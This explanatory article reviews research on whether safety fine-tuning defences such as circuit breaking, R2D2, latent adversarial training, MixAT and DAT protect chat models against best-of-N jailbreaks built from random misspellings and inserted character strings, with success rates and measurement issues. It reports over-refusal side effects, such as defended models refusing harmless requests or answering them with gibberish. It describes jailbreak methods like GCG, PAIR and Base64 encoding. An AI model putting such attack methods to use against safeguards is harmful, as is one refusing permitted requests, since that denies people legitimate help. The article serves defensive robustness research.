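# Does safety fine-tuning protect language models against many random variants of a harmful prompt?

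## Refusal training and attacks by random variation

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model trained further to answer requests. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, largely because of safety fine-tuning. This stage of training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it declines harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes the usual test of safety fine-tuning, in which researchers send each harmful request once and record whether the model refused. But an attacker can change a few letters and resend the request as often as they like, and a model that refuses the first version may answer a later one.

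### How a chat model comes to refuse

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) divide the training of a chat model into three stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it is trained on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it is trained on pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, to favour the accepted one. In the textbook's example, the request is a question about embezzling money. The accepted response calls it a felony and declines, while the rejected response starts to explain how to do it.

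Refusals enter in both of the later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into the ordinary data. Surprisingly few may be needed: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the training objective as a weighted sum of two losses, where a loss measures how improbable the model finds the response it should give:

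total loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to benign prompts)

A larger α puts more weight on safety and may cost usefulness.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes building the pairs for the preference stage by having the model answer each harmful prompt three times. A prompt yields a pair when its answers include both a refusal, which becomes the preferred response, and an unsafe answer. The recipe also adds short harmless requests with the same opening words ("Write...", "Explain..."), because otherwise nearly every short task in the safety data would be answered with a refusal. A failure that occurs once in a hundred answers has only about a 3% chance of appearing among three, so a procedure like this one will mostly find and correct frequent failures.

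Some developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point.

Later training stages can undo some of the safety gained in earlier ones. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo 3, an open model family with published intermediate versions, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. For the instruction-following version, supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0%, preference training raised it, and reinforcement learning then brought it to 3.9%. These are large reductions from the base model, but Latif and colleagues collected one response per prompt, so the figures only measure how the models respond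 to a first attempt.

All of this training uses requests in particular words, and nobody can write down every wording. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model may well understand a harmful request in a form it was never trained to refuse. The standard example at the time was Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Models such as GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, but their safety data probably contained none. *SG-Bench* (2024) likewise notes that training data cannot include every type of prompt a model will meet in use.

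Rewording a request in ordinary English can change whether a model refuses it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, fully answered a neutral, technical request for pyrotechnic calculations but refused a blunter request for the same calculations. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, attribute the difference to refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the intent behind a prompt. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe completions", where the reward in reinforcement learning is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score for the answer itself. An unsafe answer therefore earns no reward, however innocent the request looks. This change addresses obscured intent, but it does not by itself settle whether a model will resist many misspelled variants of an openly harmful request.

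Misspelling a prompt is similar to encoding it in Base64, but changes the text less. Web text is full of typing errors, so pretraining gives a model plenty of training in reading misspelled words. How much training it gets in refusing misspelled requests depends on what its developers put in the safety data.

### Tokens, greedy decoding and temperature

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number before the model processes it. A familiar word is often a single token. Changing one letter can split the word into several fragments, so the model receives a different sequence of numbers for what a person would recognize as a typo. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) suspect that small spelling changes can defeat refusal because some altered spellings keep the meaning but produce token sequences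 unlike any in the safety data. They left this hypothesis for others to test.

When a model answers, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Chat services more commonly pick the next token at random according to these probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with four candidate words, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

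Even greedy decoding can produce different outputs for the same prompt on a real server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the rounding, which occasionally changes which token is chosen.

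Chance in decoding can turn a refusal into an answer without any change to the prompt. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests, in its original wording, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 5 to 12% of the requests at temperature 0 and for 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the changes at temperature 0 are errors by the labelling model. Many of the others are shifts between refusal and partial answer, so these percentages are not attack success rates.

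### An attacker who relies on chance

Vega and colleagues call their attacker a "stochastic monkey". The attacker can send prompts and read answers but has no access to the model's weights. For each harmful request, the attacker sends multiple copies, each altered at random and independently of the others, and succeeds if the model complies with at least one. This procedure is also called a best-of-N attack, where N is the maximum number of copies.

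Better-known attacks use the results of earlier steps to choose the next one. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) builds a string of odd-looking characters to append to the request, using gradients, which are calculations on a model's weights that show which changes to the input would make a compliant answer more probable. It needs access to a model's weights and powerful hardware. PAIR needs neither gradients nor the target's weights, because it has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's replies. A random attacker checks only whether each answer complies and doesn't use it to choose the next variant. The attack is therefore easy to automate and needs few resources and no skill, but it is also a weak test of a defence.

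Random augmentation is the general term for a change to a prompt made by chance, without feedback from the model, that leaves the request readable. Vega and colleagues studied two families. String insertion puts one block of random characters before the prompt, after it or somewhere inside it. Character-level augmentation scatters single-character changes through the whole text. Here is a harmless request with each kind of change:

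| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Write a short letter thanking my neighbour for watering the plants. |
| String insertion, after | Write a short letter thanking my neighbour for watering the plants. k%7Q |
| String insertion, before | v;R2 Write a short letter thanking my neighbour for watering the plants. |
| String insertion, inside | Write a short letter thank9!xUing my neighbour for watering the plants. |
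| Character-level, editing | Write a shorq letter thanking my ne!ghbour for waterin4 the plants. |
| Character-level, insertion | Wri8te a short letter thanking my neighzbour for watering the pl=ants. |
| Character-level, deletion | Wrte a short letter thankng my neighbour for watering the plnts. |

Inserting a string at the start or end of a prompt leaves the original words intact, whereas the character-level changes damage several words at once. Vega and colleagues scaled the amount of change to the length of the prompt, because a fixed amount might garble a short prompt and barely change a long one. They always judged the answer against the original request, so a reply to a misreading of it should not count as a success.

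### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model complies with. A judge, either a person or another model, decides what counts as compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, since the rate counts requests and not attacks. This distinction matters only when a request is attempted more than once. Here, ASR refers to the rate with one attempt per request, and ASR@N is the share of requests that get at least one compliant answer in N attempts.

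Behind both lies the per-attempt success rate, the chance *p* that a single attempt at a given request gets a compliant answer. If attempts are independent and *p* stays fixed, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a model complies with a request in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one compliant answer within 90 attempts is about 60%, with no improvement in the model or the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that overlook this effect. One earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model, but it used the best of 392 answers per request for its own attack and a single answer for GCG.

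In a hypothetical test set of ten harmful requests, where every attempt uses a fresh random variant, a model complies with one request in half of attempts, with four others in 4% of attempts, and never with the other five. With one attempt per request, an average of 0.5 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.66 requests succeed, an ASR of 6.6%. With 25 attempts per request, the first request is almost certain to succeed at least once, and each of the four has a chance of 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%, so on average about 3.56 requests succeed, an ASR@25 of 35.6%.

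Two hypothetical defences show how much the measures can differ. Defence A fixes only the worst failure, reducing that request's rate to 4%, the same as the other four. Defence B leaves the worst failure unchanged and reduces the other four rates to zero.

| | ASR, one attempt | ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.6% | 35.6% |
| Defence A | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| Defence B | 5.0% | 10.0% |

A removes more than two thirds of the successes on single attempts, so it is clearly the better defence by that measure, but it does almost nothing against someone who tries 25 times. The example is artificial because it uses only three values of *p*, while real test sets contain requests of many difficulties. Researchers have fitted power laws to the growth of ASR@N with N.

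Real models can have a low success rate on single attempts and a much higher one over many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models, under many decoding settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts climbed as temperature rose. The success rate fell for many prompts, but more prompts went from practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough to produce a success over 49 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gap between single and repeated attempts on Llama 2 7B, also with unaltered prompts. One attempt at each of 50 requests produced no successes. With 100 attempts at each, half of the requests had at least one success according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the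 answers were, and all of them did according to a cruder check that looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two judges also shows that success counts over many attempts can depend heavily on how success is judged.

Those two experiments repeated prompts without altering them, so a high ASR@N on altered prompts could come partly from repetition. Vega and colleagues separated the two effects by using greedy decoding in their main experiments. Sending the plain prompt 25 times would then return the same refusal each time, so any success beyond the plain prompt's must come from the alterations. Their success measure differs slightly from ASR@25 because, for some kinds of augmentation, they required more than one compliant answer in 25 to offset the judge's mistakes.

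A fine-tuning-based defence is further training meant to make a model refuse more reliably. Two examples are circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal states on harmful content move away from their original direction, and R2D2, which trains the model to refuse prompts with adversarially optimised suffixes. Such a defence may lower ASR on plain prompts, ASR@N on randomly altered prompts, or both by very different amounts, as A and B do. A drop in ASR on plain prompts is therefore not evidence of a drop in ASR@N, which has to be measured on the same model before and after the defence, with the same alterations, N and judge.

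## How the tested defences are trained

Vega and colleagues tested random augmentations against two fine-tuning defences from 2024, circuit breaking and R2D2. For circuit breaking, they used defended versions of Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, two small open chat models. They compared the R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, also a small open chat model. Other researchers have since run similar tests on latent adversarial training and newer methods.

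None of these defences is trained on prompts with deliberately added random typing errors. Any protection against such errors has to carry over from other training inputs, which differ a good deal between defences.

### Circuit breaking

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's internal state includes a long list of numbers for every token. One can picture this list as an arrow whose direction carries information about the text's content.

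Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that a model given ordinary refusal training can still enter the internal states that produce harmful answers. If an attack gets the model past its initial refusal, the model can still complete the harmful answer. Circuit breaking therefore acts on those internal states.

The method needs two sets of text. Zou and colleagues built the "circuit breaker set" by having an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers in many categories. They discarded items whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests on which they later tested the defence. The "retain set" contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful, the latter taken from the XSTest data set. For Llama 3, they added examples of correct refusals.

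For Llama 3, the harmful requests were also removed from the training text, leaving only the harmful answers. The model already refused most harmful requests, so including them could have evoked the internal states of a refusal instead of the states the training is meant to disrupt. Without the requests, the training is not tied to any particular wording of them.

During training, each text goes through two copies of the model, the frozen original and the copy in training. The loss compares their internal states:

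loss = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*)) + *b* × ‖*g*₀ − *g*‖

In this formula, *h*₀ and *h* are the states of the original model and the trained copy on harmful text, and *g*₀ and *g* are their states on benign text. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two models start out identical, so the cosine is 1 and the distance between *g*₀ and *g* is 0. Training then turns the copy's states on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original's. Because of the max(0, …), turning them further does not lower the loss. The distance term keeps the copy's states on benign text close to the original's.

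At step *t* of *T*, the weight on disruption, *a*, is α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the weight on preservation, *b*, is α*t*/2*T*, where α is a constant. Training therefore begins with almost all the weight on disruption and ends with equal weight on both.

Zou and colleagues measured the disruption at layers 10 and 20. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) in all layers up to the 20th. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The loss does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, and a model trained this way often produces incoherent text where an ordinary chat model would refuse.

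Zou and colleagues expected this method to work whatever the wording of the prompt, and called it "attack-agnostic". They reasoned that people can word a harmful request in endless ways, but every successful attack has to end in a harmful answer. To write that answer, the model must pass through states that represent the harmful content, and they hold that these states do not depend on the attack. A developer then only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, instead of the far larger set of inputs. The defence also has many chances to work, because the circuit can break at any step in writing the answer.

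If the argument holds for random augmentation, circuit breaking should protect against misspelled requests about as well as against plain ones, because a misspelled request that succeeds still produces an answer in normal spelling on the same subject. The argument assumes that the harmful states do not depend on the attack, which is doubtful. A model's state at any point in an answer depends on all the text before it, including the request. After a garbled request, the state may therefore differ from every state the loss acted on in training. Experiments are needed to show how far the effect of training extends to similar states.

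When Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer, the defended model's internal states diverged sharply from the original's from layer 10 onward, before it had generated a word. With another prompt, they diverged only after generation began. Zou and colleagues also split the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model was well protected in its own category and less so in distant ones, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. These results suggest that coverage depends at least on subject matter, even if wording matters less.

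In their main results on HarmBench, the average attack success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. Random augmentation was not among the nine attacks.

### R2D2

R2D2 belongs to an older tradition, adversarial training, which began with image classifiers. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacks that work. In general form, the aim is to find weights that minimise the worst-case loss:

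minimise over weights: average over requests of [ maximum over allowed changes of the loss ]

For text, finding the inner maximum takes a lot of computation. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GCG as the attacker, which took about 20 minutes to produce one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training run drew 8 prompts at each of 500 steps, so generating every attack from scratch would have taken over 1,300 hours of processor time.

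They avoided this by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improving them little by little as the model changed. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw 8 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations, and update the weights.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied.

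The whole run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

The loss has three terms:

loss = −log(1 − *p*(target | *x*)) − log *p*(refusal | *x*) + loss on ordinary conversations

Here *x* is a harmful request with its suffix, and the target is the opening of a compliant answer, which GCG is designed to make more likely. The "away" term, −log(1 − *p*(target | *x*)), is close to zero when that opening is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The "toward" term, −log *p*(refusal | *x*), falls as the model becomes more likely to give the fixed refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." The last term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which preserves the model's usefulness.

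According to Vega and colleagues, the suffixes were always 20 tokens long, or around 25 characters with Zephyr's tokenizer. A typical adversarial training input was therefore an intact request followed by about 25 characters of optimised gibberish. Among the random augmentations, a random suffix of similar length is most like these training inputs. Shorter suffixes, strings placed before the request, and wrong letters scattered within it are less like them.

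The loss also leaves room for a shortcut, because only the harmful requests carry suffixes. A model could do well on all three terms by refusing any request followed by gibberish, even a harmless one. Vega and colleagues suspected that the R2D2 model had learned to do this, since it refused harmless prompts more often when they added a random suffix.

In Mazeika and colleagues' own tests, GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2 and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, previously among the most resistant models. R2D2 resisted every attack they tried better than Zephyr did, but the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. They concluded that a model may need training on several kinds of attack to withstand many attacks.

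The comparison between R2D2 and Zephyr is flawed because R2D2 did not start from Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues trained it from the Mistral 7B base model with Zephyr's training code, using supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Zephyr had both, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the missing preference stage. The circuit-breaking comparisons do not have this flaw, because Vega and colleagues compared each circuit-breaking model with the model it started from.

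### Disturbing activations instead of searching for prompts

GCG is slow because tokens are discrete. The attacker has to swap one token for another and test the result. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and every later layer works on such lists. These numbers can change by any amount. A gradient shows how to adjust all of them at once, so a handful of small steps can find a disturbance that makes a harmful answer likely.

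Continuous adversarial training (CAT) disturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the internal states at later layers. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective of LAT as

minimise over weights: average of [ loss on the clean input + λ × maximum loss over states within distance ε of the original state ]

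where λ sets the weight of the attack and ε limits its size. He and colleagues study models that classify text. For chat models, as *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes it, the disturbance is chosen to maximise the likelihood of an undesirable response.

Each round of training on a chat model has two stages. In the first, the software keeps the weights fixed and runs a harmful request through the model. It computes how each activation in the chosen layer affects the probability of a harmful answer, changes the activations slightly to make that answer more likely, and repeats. If the total disturbance exceeds ε, the software scales it back to ε. In the second stage, the software keeps the disturbance fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite it. As in R2D2, a further loss term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

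The attack half still takes most of the computation, about two thirds with eight steps per round, according to He and colleagues. But training this way is much cheaper than with token search. One comparison estimated the cost of training Zephyr at $192 with R2D2 (which uses token search), $20 with CAT and about $8 with LAT.

The refusal-feature method omits the search. It uses 32 harmful and harmless instructions to compute the direction in the model's internal states associated with refusing, then removes that direction while training the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction every four training steps because the direction shifts as the model changes.

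CAT and LAT train on requests with ordinary spelling. They might still protect against typing errors, because training against the worst disturbance of a given size should also cover any random disturbance of that size. It is less clear whether a typing error falls within the size limit. A misspelled word often has more tokens than the correct one, and so more embeddings, whereas CAT only shifts existing embeddings. LAT may protect better, because a model that handles a misspelled word correctly presumably has, after some layers, internal states close to those for the correct spelling. But this is an assumption about each model and each error, and the training does not guarantee that it holds.

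### MixAT and distributional adversarial training

Training on continuous disturbances protected poorly against rewording. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested a CAT version of Llama 3 8B on 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR, an attack that rewords requests, succeeded on 70.0% of them with the CAT model and 67.5% with the undefended model.

MixAT combines the two approaches. A language model first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The continuous attack then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so it searches around a prompt that is already adversarial. About half of the training batches use paraphrases, and the rest apply the continuous attack to the original requests. The loss has the same away, toward and usefulness terms as before.

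On Llama 3 8B, this reduced PAIR's success to 2.5%. At least one of the attacks succeeded on 25% of requests, compared with 90% without a defence. Adding GCG suffixes to the training mix lowered this to 15%. However, the model answered only 40% of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, down from 98%, so some of its resistance to attacks may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Dékány and colleagues drew ten answers to each GCG prompt from the defended Llama 3 at several temperatures, but did not test random augmentations. As temperature rose, the average success rate barely changed, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer increased, much as it does in models without this training.

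Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that the main weakness of earlier methods is their small, fixed set of training prompts. A model may refuse a harmful request with an optimised suffix but answer the same request in the past tense, because the training data contained no past-tense phrasings. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates the missing phrasings.

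Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, while a standard model only continues it from left to right. They fixed a harmful answer and had the model fill in prompts that could have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the target model and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour, 1,600 in all. CAT then disturbs the embeddings of these prompts while training the target model to refuse. A separate loss term keeps the target model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the original model.

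In one comparison, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of attacks by the same diffusion technique, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%. Hu and colleagues also report that at least one of their attacks succeeded on 36% of requests against DAT on Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% against the version of MixAT that includes GCG suffixes. DAT's advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same technique that produced its training prompts. No other attack in the set succeeded on more than 8% of requests against either model.

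Unlike MixAT's developers, Hu and colleagues tested a best-of-N attack with random augmentations, which succeeded on none of 100 requests against DAT on Llama 3 8B. They class both random variants and GCG suffixes as "model-specific" prompts, which work on one model and seldom carry over to another. The disturbed embeddings in their scheme are meant to counter these prompts, and the generated phrasings to counter natural wordings that fool many models.

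### Circuit breaking and latent training in later comparisons

Later tests have largely reproduced the original figures for circuit breaking on familiar attacks. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 2.5% for GCG and 7.5% for PAIR against Llama 3 8B. Hu and colleagues found 3% and 9%, using different requests and a different judge. The defence did much worse on attacks outside the original set. The diffusion attack succeeded on 92% of requests, and random augmentations succeeded on more than half. Even the plain request, sent repeatedly, got a harmful answer in 13% of cases, compared with 33% for the undefended model and no more than 2% for the adversarially trained ones. Schwinn (2024) had already warned in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original robustness claims might be too optimistic. These results count against the claim that the defence works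 regardless of the attack.

Circuit breaking lowers attack success rates, but it can also make models answer harmless prompts with gibberish, which refusal counts miss. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. With circuit breaking, Llama 3 gave gibberish in 77% of its responses and Mistral in 22.1%. Zou and colleagues had found a much milder effect, with Llama 3 failing to answer 6.2% of harmless requests from real conversations. The different prompts probably explain much of the gap, since tests of excessive refusal mostly use harmless requests that look harmful, which are the most likely to trigger the circuit breaker by mistake. Scores on XSTest can't resolve the difference, because circuit breaking uses XSTest in training.

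Circuit breaking has a better record on a different problem, resistance to tampering, where an attacker retrains the model's weights to remove its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier benchmark that ranked circuit breaking best at this. They also combined it with LAT by disturbing the model's internal states at six layers while training with the circuit-breaking loss. Overall, the combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone, but it resisted some prompt-based attacks better.

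Results for a defence can also depend on which copy of the model researchers test. Dékány and colleagues compared the publicly released LAT version of Llama 3 8B with one they trained themselves using the public code, and could not reproduce the released model's robustness. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the released model and on 67.5% against the retrained one. GCG alone succeeded on 0% and 17.5%, respectively.

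With only 40 requests, chance could account for some of this difference. When Dékány and colleagues generated their attacks three times against a single CAT model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded was 70%, 40% and 55%. But the two LAT models also differed on ordinary school science questions, where the released model scored 73.1% and the retrained one 57.9%, and such scores hardly varied between repeated training runs of MixAT. The public code and the public model evidently do not provide the same defence, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

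| Defence | Harmful inputs in training | What would have to carry over to random augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Harmful requests and answers in normal spelling; for Llama 3, answers without their requests | The change in internal states, from normally spelled text to answers that follow a garbled request |
| R2D2 | Intact requests followed by 20 optimised tokens | Refusal, from optimised suffixes of one length to random strings of any length or position, and to damaged words |
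| CAT | Plain requests with disturbed embeddings | Refusal, from shifted embeddings of the original tokens to different and often longer token sequences |
| LAT | Plain requests with disturbed internal states | Refusal, from the worst disturbance within a size limit to whatever disturbance a typing error causes |
| MixAT | Plain and paraphrased requests with disturbed embeddings; GCG suffixes in one version | The same as for CAT, starting from a wider range of wordings |
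| DAT | Generated prompts that fit harmful answers, with disturbed embeddings | The same as for CAT, starting from prompts chosen because they worked on the undefended model |

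## Experiments on the same model before and after a defence

Vega and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these defences also work against random augmentations. They attacked three models and a defended version of each in the same way, then compared the success rates.

### Three models and their defended versions

The test set was SORRY-Bench, which has 450 requests, 10 in each of 45 categories. Some categories cover serious crimes, but others include unqualified medical advice or promoting a political belief, so complying is not always dangerous, and even a carefully trained model answers some of the unaltered requests.

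For each request, Vega and colleagues made 25 altered copies with each of three kinds of string insertion and three kinds of character-level change. The number of inserted or altered characters was 5% of the prompt's length. Including the original prompt, each model received 151 prompts per request, or nearly 68,000 in all. The models used greedy decoding and had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). The judge was the fine-tuned version of Mistral that accompanies SORRY-Bench. For strings inserted inside the prompt and for all character-level changes, success required at least two or three compliant answers out of 25.

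They give each defended model's result as a change from the original model. The table below adds those changes to the original rates and averages the three kinds of augmentation in each family. Each altered rate is therefore the rate an attacker could expect from 25 copies made with a single kind of augmentation.

| Model | Plain prompt, one attempt | String insertion, 25 attempts | Character-level, 25 attempts |
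|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breaking | 13.5% | 23.7% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 25.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 9.4% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| R2D2 | 62.0% | 75.9% | 76.3% |

All three defences lowered the success rate for every kind of augmentation, so at least some of the protection extends to augmented prompts. But in each defended model, character-level variants succeeded on more requests than plain prompts did. Mistral with circuit breaking complied with 61 of the 450 plain requests, and with about 149 when the attacker could try 25 character-level variants of each.

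A test on plain prompts alone would also have made Mistral with circuit breaking look much safer than Llama 3 without it, since Mistral complied with 13.5% of plain requests and Llama 3 with 23.6%. Their compliance rates were close on character-level variants (33.2% and 35.6%), and both were 33.8% with random editing.

Of the three baseline models, only Llama 3 had already gone through explicit safety training, although Mistral and Zephyr also refused some requests. Circuit breaking achieved more on Mistral than on Llama 3, and Vega and colleagues think this is probably because Mistral had more room to improve. The comparison between Zephyr and R2D2 is the weakest of the three because R2D2 was not trained from Zephyr.

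R2D2's protection also varied considerably with the type of character-level change. The success rate fell from 95.8% to 68.9% with random editing and from 96.7% to 73.6% with insertion, but only from 96.2% to 86.4% with deletion. This may be because editing and insertion scatter stray symbols through the prompt, while deletion adds none. If R2D2 learned to refuse anything that contains gibberish, it would refuse fewer prompts altered by deletion. Circuit breaking, which involves no gibberish in training, produced more similar success rates across the three types, between 31.6% and 34.2% for Mistral and between 14.2% and 18.4% for Llama 3.

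### The size of the gap depends on the scale

Whether a defence works less well on altered prompts than on plain ones depends on how one measures its effect. The simplest measure is the drop in percentage points. Circuit breaking lowered Mistral's rate by practically the same amount on plain prompts (65.3 − 13.5 = 51.8 points) and on prompts with character-level changes (85.7 − 33.2 = 52.5 points).

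Circuit breaking had a larger proportional effect on plain prompts if one counts successful attacks, but a larger one on character-level variants if one counts failed attacks. It removed 79% of the successes on plain prompts (51.8 of 65.3 percentage points) and 61% of those on character-level variants (52.5 of 85.7). The share of requests that Mistral refused or otherwise failed to answer rose by a factor of 2.5 on plain prompts, from 34.7% to 86.5%, and by a factor of 4.7 on character-level variants, from 14.3% to 66.8%.

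Log-odds avoid this problem because they treat successes and failures symmetrically. The odds of success are the success rate *s* divided by the failure rate, *s*/(1 − *s*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For Mistral, the fall in log-odds is:

plain prompts: ln(0.653/0.347) − ln(0.135/0.865) = 0.63 − (−1.86) = 2.49

character-level variants: ln(0.857/0.143) − ln(0.332/0.668) = 1.79 − (−0.70) = 2.49

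In both cases, the odds of success fell to about a twelfth of their earlier value. The next table gives all three measures for each pair, calculated from the rates in the first table.

| Pair | Prompts | Fall in percentage points | Share of successes removed | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, circuit breaking | Plain | 51.8 | 79% | 2.49 |
| | String insertion | 59.3 | 71% | 2.76 |
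| | Character-level | 52.5 | 61% | 2.49 |
| Llama 3, circuit breaking | Plain | 14.2 | 60% | 1.09 |
| | String insertion | 12.8 | 51% | 0.86 |
| | Character-level | 19.6 | 55% | 1.07 |
| Zephyr and R2D2 | Plain | 23.6 | 28% | 1.29 |
| | String insertion | 18.0 | 19% | 1.59 |
| | Character-level | 19.9 | 21% | 2.06 |

Each defence removes a smaller proportion of successes on altered prompts than on plain ones. In log-odds, circuit breaking has about the same effect on plain prompts and character-level variants, while R2D2 has a larger effect on altered prompts than on plain ones. The judge's threshold has little effect on these results. Counting a single compliant answer out of 25 as a success raises the success rates on altered prompts, but the falls in log-odds for character-level variants are 2.6, 1.0 and 2.1.

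The figure for R2D2 is less certain than the others. Zephyr complied with so many character-level variants that only about 17 of the 450 requests failed, and log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in such a low count. If ten more requests had failed, the fall in log-odds would have been 1.6 instead of 2.1.

The rate that remains after the defence matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model. A developer who tested the defended Mistral only on plain prompts would expect a rate of 13.5%, but it would be about 2.5 times as high once attackers used 25 character-level variants. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether the training's effect depends on the original spelling. If it does, the effect should shrink on altered text, but for circuit breaking it shrinks very little by this measure. That fits the reasoning of Zou and colleagues, who designed the method to act on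 harmful answers whatever the prompt looks like. The support is weak, though, because the plain and altered rates differ in more than spelling.

### One attempt against 25

The plain rates come from one attempt per request and the altered rates from 25, so both the wording and the number of tries differ. Because decoding is greedy, repeating the plain prompt would add practically nothing to the plain rates, but the altered rates still don't show how often a single altered prompt succeeds.

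Allowing more attempts can make a defence look weaker against altered text even if it works equally well on every spelling. Suppose that each attempt at any request has a 10% chance of success, and that a defence reduces this to 2% however the request is spelled. With one attempt, the success rate falls from 10% to 2%, so the defence removes 80% of successes. With 25 independent attempts, it falls from 92.8% (1 − 0.9²⁵) to 39.7% (1 − 0.98²⁵), so the defence removes only 57%. These proportions are close to the 79% and 61% for Mistral.

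Log-odds don't solve the problem either. For the same hypothetical defence, they fall by 1.7 with one attempt and by 3.0 with 25. A defence that protects every attempt equally well can look worse over many attempts on one scale and better on another. Circuit breaking's matching falls in log-odds therefore don't prove that it protects equally well against a plain prompt and a single altered one.

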